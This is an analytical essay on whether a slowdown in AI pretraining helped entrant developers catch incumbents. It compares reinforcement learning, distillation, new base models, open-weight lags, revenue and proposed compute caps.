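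For example, suppose an incumbent's base costs $100 million and an entrant's costs $10 million, and the incumbent spends $20 million a year on inference. To give equally good answers to the same number of customers, the entrant would spend $90 million to $160 million a year on inference. The extra spending would use up its $90 million saving on training in 8 to 15 months. A company with few customers can afford the extra inference, but the cost will rise as it gains customers.

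In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off as models used more reasoning tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. A weak base can therefore match a stronger one's ordinary performance by using more tokens, but not its best performance. If Ord is right that much of the gain from RL comes from longer answers, the same limit applies to that part of the gain.

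The evidence is limited because many of the training figures are estimates, some groups contain few models, and the groups mix models made at different times with different methods. Ruiloba Portilla avoids some of these problems by comparing two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute to train gpt-oss-120b as to train gpt-oss-20b. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every amount of inference.

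How much each model gained from extra reasoning depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the larger model tends to benefit more on harder benchmarks, though he measured each gain from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort. If he is right, extra reasoning will help an entrant more with routine work than with the difficult tasks on which the leading companies compete.

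### What an entrant can repair

A lack of good reasoning habits is the easiest weakness to fix. Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on examples that showed the four habits before giving it RL, and it then matched or surpassed Qwen. They got a similar result by continuing Llama's pretraining on web pages about mathematics, filtered to emphasise the same habits. A base that responds badly to RL may therefore need a short period of training on text that shows these habits rather than a larger pretraining run.

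*OctoThinker* (2025) applies this idea to Llama more systematically, with two stages of mid-training before RL. The first stage steadily improves the model's mathematics. The second is shorter, makes smaller and smaller updates to the model, and branches into several versions trained on different mixtures of data. A developer can start the second stage from any point in the first, so it can try several mixtures without repeating the longer first stage.

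Training on another model's solutions can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a version that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The distilled model solved more problems at every number of attempts, so it had gained range as well as reliability. Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on one set of mathematics problems, once by RL and once by imitating worked solutions. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the RL version scored higher with one attempt (40.8 per cent to 36.0), but the imitation version scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9 per cent to 55.2). An entrant can combine the two methods, as DeepSeek did with R1, using worked solutions to widen the model's range before RL makes it reliable.

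The effects of training on another model's solutions depend on the base. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Gemma on solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse at everything outside mathematics, while Qwen3 kept or improved some of its other abilities, probably because the solutions resembled its own. An entrant that distils a rival's model into an unrelated base may therefore gain in one subject and lose in others.

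An entrant may not need many problems for the RL itself. Tan and colleagues held the total amount of training fixed and found that using each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but using each one 100 times did. At the prices developers pay for tasks, reusing problems could save a small company a lot of money.

These repairs can take very little compute, as DeepSeek showed by distilling R1 into Qwen. A competitive product takes more, judging by how much Cursor used for Composer 2.

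The experiments show only one cheap way to replace the breadth that comes from a larger pretraining run, which is to copy from a model that already has it. Under the hypothetical freeze, Firm B could probably match Firm A in mathematics and short programming tasks with better RL, or by learning from A's outputs if A sells access to them. B's model would still have less factual knowledge, cost several times as much to produce an equally good answer, and improve more slowly when trained on the hardest tasks. A tenfold pretraining advantage is therefore still worth a good deal after RL, but a rival with better training methods can overcome it on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

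## The return to new and larger bases

If a bigger pretraining run still gives an advantage after RL, the leading developers had good reason to return to such runs once they could afford them. Google released a new base in November 2025, and OpenAI had done so by April 2026. It is harder to tell how much larger these bases were. Their size matters because a cap on pretraining compute would stop a developer from training a larger base, but not from replacing an old base with a better one of the same size.

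A base model is new if its developer pretrained it from scratch, and larger if it has more parameters. A cap would limit compute, and a new or larger base doesn't necessarily take more compute to train. A developer can also get a better base from the same compute by using cleaner data or better methods.

### Google went first

Google used a lot of compute for pretraining even when scaling up RL would have taken relatively little. If its post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 per cent of its pretraining compute, the top of the range that Kourabi and Patel thought likely, then tripling post-training would have required extra compute equal to 10 per cent of the pretraining total, compared with 200 per cent for tripling pretraining. By Epoch AI's reasoning, Google could still have gained plenty from RL with little extra compute.

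Google pretrained a new base for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes the model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. In a post reproduced by Kellogg (2025), he rejected the popular belief that scaling was over and said the pretraining gain from Gemini 2.5 to 3 was "as big as we've ever seen". He was promoting his company's product, however, and better pretraining does not necessarily mean a larger pretraining run.

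Outsiders disagreed about the model's size. Kellogg called Gemini 3 "a much larger model". A day later, Tunguz (2025), in *The Scaling Wall Was A Mirage*, cited the same post by Vinyals but wrote, without giving a source, that Gemini 3 had one trillion parameters, the same as Gemini 2.5. Kellogg's evidence was that larger open-weight models tend to answer more factual questions correctly, and that Gemini 3 Pro was unusually accurate. This fits the earlier evidence that factual knowledge depends far more on pretraining than on RL, but better data could also have improved accuracy. Even if Tunguz is right, Google may have used much more compute, since training a model of the same size on three times as much text takes three times the compute.

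Google probably started work on Gemini 3 long before it came out. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, ten months before its release. If most of the pretraining data ends then, Google may have been preparing this run while commentators were still arguing over GPT-4.5.

Meta and xAI also kept scaling in 2025, so OpenAI is the only large developer that clearly went a long time without a larger base in its main products. The slowdown therefore resembles a cap less than the reports of late 2024 suggested. A cap would have restricted all of these companies at once, but OpenAI had to compete with rivals that were still free to scale.

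### When OpenAI replaced its base

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* gives no source for the claim in its title. The claim that GPT-5.5 is a new base model is well supported. Shortly before the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that a model code-named Spud was "a new base" and "a new pretrain", and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* confirms that Spud was GPT-5.5. But neither Brockman nor OpenAI, in its launch announcement, called it the first new base since GPT-4.5.

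OpenAI's regulatory filings suggest that an earlier model also had a new base. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training data. The form includes a field for whether the model depends on an earlier one. There, OpenAI described each of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model".

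| Model | Release in the EU | Web crawl ends | Latest data of any kind | Text (tokens) | Video (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 | over 10 trillion | 10,000 to 1 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | December 2025 | February 2026 | over 10 trillion | over 1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 | over 10 trillion | over 1 million |

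The figures come from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content* for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (all 2026).

Taken at face value, the first of these filings means OpenAI had a new base four months before GPT-5.5. The Next Web would then be wrong, and so would Kourabi and Patel's statement that the whole GPT-5 series used GPT-4o's base. Patel and colleagues could still have been right that OpenAI had deployed no successful full-scale pretraining run since GPT-4o, because they published that claim on 28 November 2025, 13 days before GPT-5.2 came out. By early January, Kourabi and Patel reported that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems.

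However, the form is mainly meant to inform copyright holders and others with an interest in the data, and it has no question about pretraining runs. OpenAI might describe a model as new even if it had made the model by heavily retraining an old base. The crawl dates don't rule this out, because a developer can train an existing base on recent web pages during mid-training.

AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026), an outside evaluation of an earlier version of the filing, lists GPT-5.5 as a new model but gives its publication date as 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. The version OpenAI updated on 29 July 2026 has the correct date. AIAL may have made a mistake, but if OpenAI's earlier version gave the August date, the company may have been treating GPT-5.5 as a continuation of GPT-5 for legal purposes.

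GPT-5.2 probably had a new base, since the filing and analysts' tests of the model's knowledge of recent events both indicate one. If so, OpenAI replaced the base of its main models 19 months after GPT-4o, or 23 months after if GPT-5.5 was the first replacement. The end of 2025 is still a reasonable date for the end of the pause, though OpenAI's own pause may have lasted into spring 2026.

OpenAI was trying to return to larger runs for most of that time. Brockman told Kantrowitz that since about autumn 2024 he had spent most of his effort on chip infrastructure and on supporting the teams that build software for big training runs. He also said that Spud reflected perhaps two years of research. A company under a cap could have spent that effort on something else, so an incumbent that knew larger runs were forbidden might adapt better than the slowdown suggests.

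### Signs that GPT-5.5 was larger

The filings contain very little information about size. OpenAI ticked the highest box for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", for all three models, but DeepSeek could have ticked it for V3 too. Only video moved up a box, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The increase could be slight or enormous, and it might not have come from pretraining, because the form combines all stages of training.

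OpenAI's launch announcement hinted that GPT-5.5 was a larger model. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) says that larger models are often slower to serve, but that GPT-5.5 produces each token as quickly as GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI also charged twice as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. When Kantrowitz asked what Spud would do better, Brockman mentioned "big model smell", an informal term for the way larger models seem to grasp what a user wants.

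Together, these clues make it likely that GPT-5.5 is larger than GPT-5.4. They don't show that it is larger than GPT-4.5, or that its pretraining took more compute.

OpenAI's own results suggest where the new model improved. The Pro versions reason for longer. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information online, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, with the hardest in tier 4. All scores are percentages.

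| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 75.1 | 82.7 | – | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 57.7 | 58.6 | – | – |
| GDPval | 83.0 | 84.9 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
| BrowseComp | 82.7 | 84.4 | 89.3 | 90.1 |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | 47.6 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| FrontierMath, tier 4 | 27.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 39.6 |

GPT-5.5 improved on every test, but some gains were small for a model with a new base. On tier 4, it beat GPT-5.4 by more than 8 points, but GPT-5.4 Pro beat the standard GPT-5.5, and the two Pro versions were less than 2 points apart. A company with the older model could therefore have closed the gap with the standard GPT-5.5 on these problems by spending more on inference. This is expensive, since GPT-5.5 Pro costs six times as much per token as the standard version. Tier 4 also has only about 50 problems, so each one is worth about 2 points.

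The comparison may understate the value of the new base. OpenAI had released several models since GPT-5.2, so if GPT-5.4 shared GPT-5.2's base, the company had already spent months improving what that base could do. GPT-5.5 was the first model on the new base, and Brockman told Kantrowitz to expect an early version of what was coming. But the gains can't all be credited to pretraining, because OpenAI also trained the new base with RL.

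OpenAI's leaders evidently thought that progress without a new base had been slower than it could have been. At the launch of GPT-5.5, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the previous two years "surprisingly slow", according to Natural 20's *I would say, like, I think the last two years have been* (2026). Those two years include o1, o3 and GPT-5. He may have been raising expectations for the next models, but a company satisfied with RL on an old base would have had less reason to say this.

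### Why larger models became practical to sell

OpenAI charged developers a fifteenth as much for input to GPT-5.5 as it had for GPT-4.5, and a fifth as much for output. It could also offer GPT-5.5 to far more customers. If GPT-5.5 was a large model, the cost of serving such models must have fallen a great deal in 14 months.

New hardware is part of the explanation. A large model's parameters have to be spread over many chips, which must exchange data for every token. OpenAI says it designed GPT-5.5 for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems, each of which links 72 chips so that they can exchange data quickly. Nvidia told Axios that its new chips cut the cost per token of running models like GPT-5.5 by up to 35 times. That is a seller's best case, and real savings are probably smaller. OpenAI also increased the speed of token generation by more than 20 per cent by using its own coding agent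 to analyse weeks of customer traffic and rewrite how it divided work between parts of a chip.

The Next Web reported that total costs would be lower with GPT-5.5 in most workflows. OpenAI said only that the model used fewer tokens for most users of Codex, its coding tool. At twice the price per token, a job becomes cheaper only if it uses less than half as many tokens.

Google had an advantage in hardware because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, and trained Gemini 3 entirely on them. Patel and colleagues estimate that Google's newest TPU costs it about 44 per cent less to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, though its peak performance is about 10 per cent lower. Anthropic has secured a million of these chips. The same analysts estimate that it is buying 400,000 for about $10 billion and renting the rest under a contract worth $42 billion. Anthropic will use many of them to serve customers,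 but few entrants could commit that much money for any purpose.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, 16 days before GPT-5.5 came out. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. The price suggests a larger model, as do rumours of an Anthropic model larger than Opus. But price is an unreliable guide to size. Anthropic had cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds within a year, so Mythos Preview was only about 1.7 times as expensive as Claude Opus 4, and nobody outside the company knows whether the Opus models also became smaller.

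There appears to be no reliable public estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would probably have blocked GPT-4.5. If better methods let OpenAI train GPT-5.5 with less than that, the cap might have allowed it.

### The bases available to followers

A base model can have more parameters than another and still take less compute to pretrain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model on which Cursor built Composer 2, has about 55 per cent more parameters than DeepSeek's V3 but uses fewer of them for each token, and its pretraining took an estimated 10 per cent less compute.

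Cursor chose this base over others more than a year after V3 came out, so Moonshot had evidently made a competitive model without a bigger compute budget than DeepSeek's (unless it trained on more data than reported). GPT-4.5 probably used 40 to 190 times as much compute. A cap of 10^26 FLOP on every developer would not have restricted Moonshot, which could have trained a base with 30 times more compute if it could find the chips. Cursor got the chips for a larger base by partnering with SpaceX, though it may also have wanted to stop depending on other companies' models.

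### A second test of who gained

If the pause helped entrants, their gap with the leaders should have narrowed while it lasted and widened after it ended. The widening would help distinguish the effect of the pause from that of published research and experience. Those help entrants more as time goes by, so if they were the main reasons for entrants' progress, the gap should have kept narrowing in 2026.

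A wider gap in 2026 would not settle the question, however, because the incumbents were also spending more on RL, and Amodei had predicted that this would reduce the number of competitors whatever happened to pretraining. Looking at which kinds of test the gap grew on could help separate the two causes. RL did little for factual knowledge, so a growing gap there would suggest that pretraining was responsible. If entrants fell behind only on long programming jobs, a shortage of compute and tasks for RL would be a better explanation.

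Google released its new base in November 2025, while OpenAI may have waited until April 2026. If new bases widened the gap, entrants should have started losing ground to Google first, then to OpenAI. This test is weaker if GPT-5.2 already had a new base, because the two releases would then be less than a month apart.

The result also depends on whether one measures the gap in time or in performance. Suppose entrants are always six months behind, and the best models improve by 10 points a year on some index. The gap is then 5 points. If everyone speeds up to 16 points a year, the gap grows to 8 points, even though entrants are still six months behind. The lag in months better measures whether entrants can keep up, but customers comparing two products on the same day will notice the difference in performance.

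Finally, entrants need time to respond. DeepSeek released V3 about seven months after GPT-4o, so if entrants' lag grew for half a year after Gemini 3 and then shrank, that would be consistent with ordinary imitation. If the lag kept growing, that would be better evidence that entrants could no longer afford to follow and that a cap on larger bases would have helped them.

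## Who gained, compared across the cases

A developer can gain by catching up with the best model or extending its lead, by increasing its revenue, or by attracting more users. Customers also gain if competition lowers prices, even when no developer profits. During the pretraining slowdown, entrants roughly kept pace on tests and helped bring prices down, but OpenAI and Anthropic had the largest known gains in revenue.

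### The cases side by side

The table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It compares each developer's last rated model before o1-preview with its best non-"Pro" model before 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3. DeepSeek's scores are approximate because they come from other editions of the index, in Epoch AI's comparisons of open and closed models and of American and Chinese models. Revenue is annualised. OpenAI's figures come from its finance chief, Anthropic's from press reports and Cursor's from IDC. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

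| Developer | Starting model | Training compute of a later model (FLOP, estimated) | Main method | ECI | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | RL and longer reasoning, probably on an old base | 129.3 to 150.0 | $6 billion to over $20 billion in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Mid-sized models trained for programming | 130.0 to 147.2 | about $1 billion to about $9 billion in 2025 |
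| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | Mostly pretraining | 127.3 to 146.7 | – |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | 2.2 × 10^24 (Llama 4 Maverick) | Larger pretraining, then distillation | 129.1 to 133.1 | – |
| xAI | Grok 2 | 5.0 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | Larger pretraining, then very large RL | 130.8 to 147.4 | – |
| DeepSeek | V2 | 3.8 × 10^24 (V3.2-Exp) | Cheap new base, then RL | about 125 to about 145 | – |
| Moonshot | none rated | 4.2 × 10^24 (Kimi K2 Thinking) | Cheap new base, then RL | 145.6 at the end | – |
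| Cursor | none | – | RL on an open-weight base | – | nearly $2.6 billion by June 2026 |

Epoch calls its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The figure for Maverick is low partly because it leaves out the training of Behemoth, its teacher model.

Apart from Meta, the developers with two scores all improved by 17 to 21 points. The incumbents OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gained 19 on average, and the entrants DeepSeek and xAI gained 18. Meta gained only 4, so the comparison depends on which group it belongs to. The entrants did better if Meta counts as an incumbent, which lowers the incumbents' average to 15, but worse if it counts as an entrant, which lowers the entrants' average to 14. We therefore can't tell from the scores which group the pause favoured.

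DeepSeek improved a lot but started and ended about 5 points behind the best model, although R1 had come within 3 points of o1 in January 2025. By these estimates, GPT-5 used about 17 times as much compute as DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp and scored roughly 5 points higher, while Grok 4 used about 130 times as much and scored roughly 2 points higher. Compute predicted scores poorly even within OpenAI, where GPT-4.5 used nearly six times as much as GPT-5 and scored 12 points lower.

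### Why measures of the gap disagree

Many entrants publish their models' parameters, and most incumbents don't. The gap between open-weight and closed models, which several groups have measured, is therefore a rough proxy for the gap between entrants and incumbents.

Cloutier and colleagues find that open models have been catching up faster and faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and use different benchmarks for each. The first open contender of the early scaling era trailed by 35.8 points when it appeared. In the reasoning era, R1 trailed by 12.1 points, and open models took 8.5 months to match the closed model that began the era. In the agentic era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

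Epoch AI found a nearly constant lag of about three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. The earlier estimate has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the difference between the two means little.

The two groups roughly agree about 2026 but disagree about the years before, mainly because they measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models took to match the model that began an era, when a leader had just found something new. Epoch averages the gap over the whole period, including the summer of 2024, when Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Including weeks with no gap makes Epoch's average shorter than the time it takes to copy a breakthrough.

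Epoch also treats near-ties more generously. For each day in 2026, it compared the best open model with earlier closed ones across many random resamplings of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. Requiring a higher score outright raises the lag from four months to six. The six-month figure fits the rest of Epoch's data better. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

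Cloutier and colleagues have very few cases to support their claim that each era halves the catching-up time, and a fall from 8.5 months to 6 is only about 30%. Their points aren't comparable between eras either, because they set the best result in each era to 100. They report that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 120 in the reasoning era. More frequent releases probably make each new model a smaller step, which a follower can match sooner.

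The choice of index can matter as much as the method. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each new open model's lag from the date a closed model first reached its score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By that measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release, because o1-preview had already reached its score. On Epoch's index, R1 scored 4 points more than o1-preview, and the first closed model to match it was o1, released 46 days before R1. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that leaders release models at intervals, so an analyst has to count from the closed model just above or just below the follower, or fit a line through all the closed models.

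Followers look further behind on tests they couldn't prepare for. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model looked about two months behind the leaders on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's. DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent on a set of mathematics competition problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 to GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI is hardly neutral about Chinese competition, but it had committed to its tests before seeing the results. Epoch warns that public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are.

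The gap between the best American and Chinese models has been longer. Epoch AI puts it at seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The gap is longer partly because Meta's models count as open but not as Chinese. Epoch also defined a tie more narrowly for this comparison, treating two models as equal only if they were within one point of each other.

### Revenue, users and prices

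According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Revenue Rises Via Compute Expansion*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. The company's computing capacity grew almost in proportion, from 0.2 to 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts, so revenue per gigawatt stayed at about $10 billion. A shortage of chips may have limited sales, or OpenAI may have bought chips to meet demand. In either case, an entrant with an equally good model but few chips could not have served the same customers.

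Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in 2025 and OpenAI's roughly threefold, although Anthropic started much smaller and OpenAI added more dollars. General test scores don't explain the difference, since Anthropic trailed OpenAI on Epoch's index. Cloutier and colleagues credit Claude Code, and put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by August 2026. Test scores can also matter little to customers, including Cloutier and colleagues themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own combined benchmark, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

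Much less is known about entrants' revenue. Cursor's $2.6 billion is more than OpenAI was earning in 2023, but Cursor paid other developers for many of the models its customers used, so its revenue doesn't show how much its own models were worth.

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, provides some indirect evidence. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed models took 96 per cent of model revenue there between May and September 2025. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that open models processed nearly a third of the tokens by late 2025. If both figures apply to the same period, closed models earned about 12 times as much per token as open models.

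Open models have since gained many users on OpenRouter. By August 2026, eight of the ten busiest models by tokens were open, though as of June open models still did not lead in number of requests. But many customers of OpenAI and Anthropic buy from them directly, so OpenRouter's figures overstate open models' share of the whole market. Both articles draw on a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which also found that 73 per cent of large companies had adopted closed models and 57 per cent open ones. Incumbents also had a head start with individual users. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes people using ChatGPT to plan trips, manage budgets and make sense of symptoms.

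Buyers gained a great deal from falling prices. Mozilla calculates that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price of equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Mozilla attributes much of the drop to open models, citing price cuts that followed Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models in 2024. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and some of those cuts came before the pause.

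Incumbents have lowered prices too, mainly by selling smaller models. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini as the American model about as capable and as cheap as DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more. A customer satisfied with that level of performance could therefore get a similar price from OpenAI.

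The best performance has not become cheaper in the same way, since OpenAI charged twice as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4. Most customers also cannot avoid buying from a provider by running the best open models themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes and Mozilla's recommended set-up for it needs at least 64 AI chips. Buyers benefit from such a model mainly because several hosting companies can compete to run it.

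### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. Each closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both halve the compute they need, the leader still has ten times as much.

A risky idea costs less to try on a small training run, and Epoch cites DeepSeek's GRPO as one example of what companies training at smaller scale can invent. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some inventions also save more compute on larger training runs, which helps the leaders most. Epoch therefore expects the leaders to invent faster,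 if anything.

Copying works better. In 2021, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, within seven months of its release and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's system scored 80 per cent on one measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, and Epoch estimates that it took about half the compute. Reasoning models spread at least as quickly. Even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would be improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy from followers, most easily from those that publish their work.

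Epoch thinks distillation helps followers the most, because the leaders have already paid for the model that produces the training data. It cites a comparison in which human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Even so, Epoch expects followers with a tenth of the compute to fall short, unless perhaps there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. It suspects followers' lag has stayed constant because the difference in total compute has too.

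The measured lags allow a rough check of Epoch's view that copying and distillation help a lot but not quite enough. Epoch also reports that better methods and data cut the compute needed to develop a given model to about a third each year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of a leader's compute would have to wait about 25 months to match the leader's current model. Open models have instead been four to eight months behind, the lag expected from a compute disadvantage of only 1.4 to 2.1 times. Followers with a tenth of the compute therefore seem to have made up a factor of five to seven, which is more than most innovations provide and agrees well with Epoch's view.

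### Whether the pause helped entrants catch up

The table below shows, on several measures, whether open models' lag shrank during the pause and grew afterwards. The cybersecurity data come from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), as reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

| Measure of open models' lag | Before the pause | During it | Afterwards |
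|---|---|---|---|
| Lag at release (Raschka) | 71 days (Llama 3.1) | 130 days (R1) | 95 days (Kimi K3), 64 (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 175 (Amazon Ergo) |
| Time to match an era's first closed model (Cloutier and colleagues) | – | 8.5 months | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | – | 6 to 10 months | 4 to 7 months |
| Gap in benchmark scores (Mozilla) | 0.5 points | near zero | 3.3 points |

Only Mozilla's gap did both, and it is measured in points, not months. On the other measures, the best open models were at least as close after the pause as during it. Other results from 2026 don't change this much. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a slightly longer lag for October 2026 than Cloutier and colleagues' general figures. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) discusses a trend line on one popular index that has open models catching up on 3 December 2026, but doubts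 it because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind on a related index.

Entrants also enlarged their base models, so their catching up after the pause doesn't show that larger bases had stopped mattering. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2 in 2025 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. The second figure is nearly twice what training on 15.5 trillion tokens would require. Kimi K3's file is 1.56 terabytes and stores most parameters in about half a byte each, which suggests the model has almost three trillion parameters, compared with K2.5's one trillion.

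The period just before the pause better supports the idea that a stall helps followers. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the best score on Epoch's index rose only about 4 points. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI working to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. Meta's best model improved by 16 points between July 2023 and July 2024, mostly because Meta increased training compute from 8 × 10^23 FLOP to 3.8 × 10^25, somewhat more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The gap between open and closed models then disappeared for about seven weeks, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

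This looks more like a common ceiling than anything that happened in 2025. The leaders were barely improving, and Meta, a follower with enough money, trained a base model as large as theirs. RL then gave the leaders a new way to improve. Epoch AI finds that the frontier gained 14 points a year after o1-preview, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. It dates the acceleration to April 2024, several months before o1-preview, so RL may not explain all of it. But Caputo expected crowding only if new methods left general capability roughly unchanged, and they didn't. One case can't prove him right, particularly since Meta had an incumbent's budget.

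Several other changes in the same period had opposing effects on competition. Export controls held back Chinese entrants, so an entrant with free access to chips might have done better than DeepSeek. New chips helped whoever could buy them, and the largest buyers were American. The installed computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months, so it nearly tripled between September 2024 and the end of 2025. Distillation and published research helped entrants. Epoch notes that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason, while Meta and Alibaba have at times moved the other way. When a strong developer stops publishing its models, the gap between open and closed models can widen even if no company has fallen behind.

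The most reliable comparisons are within one company over a few months, when its staff and access to chips hardly changed. DeepSeek gained almost 7 points on Epoch's index between V3 and R1 with about 5 per cent more compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 8 points higher than GPT-4o, while o1 scored almost 14 points higher than GPT-4o and probably took far less compute than GPT-4.5. These results support the view that RL was the better use of compute at the time, whichever company did it.

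A comparison between companies can also be convincing if other factors should have produced the opposite result. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek, faced no export controls and, by April 2025, could learn from DeepSeek's published methods. Yet Llama 4 Maverick scored the same as V3, which was three months older, and nearly 7 points lower than R1. A large computing budget and experience training frontier-scale base models were evidently not enough to keep a developer ahead.

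OpenAI and Anthropic multiplied their revenue even though, by late 2025, customers could choose cheap open models that trailed the best closed ones by a few months. Cheap substitutes normally slow a seller's growth. Entrants could come close on benchmarks without winning a similar share of revenue, and the incumbents' products, chips and existing customers explain that better than their base models do.

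## How a legal cap would differ from the slowdown

The slowdown resembled a common ceiling, but the most detailed proposal for a legal cap would amount to a freeze. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set it out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

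### What the proposals would limit

The draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and any run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars. DeepSeek's V3, a base model known for being cheap to train, used about three times as much compute as the agreement would allow. Post-training, including any further training of existing models, would have a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP.

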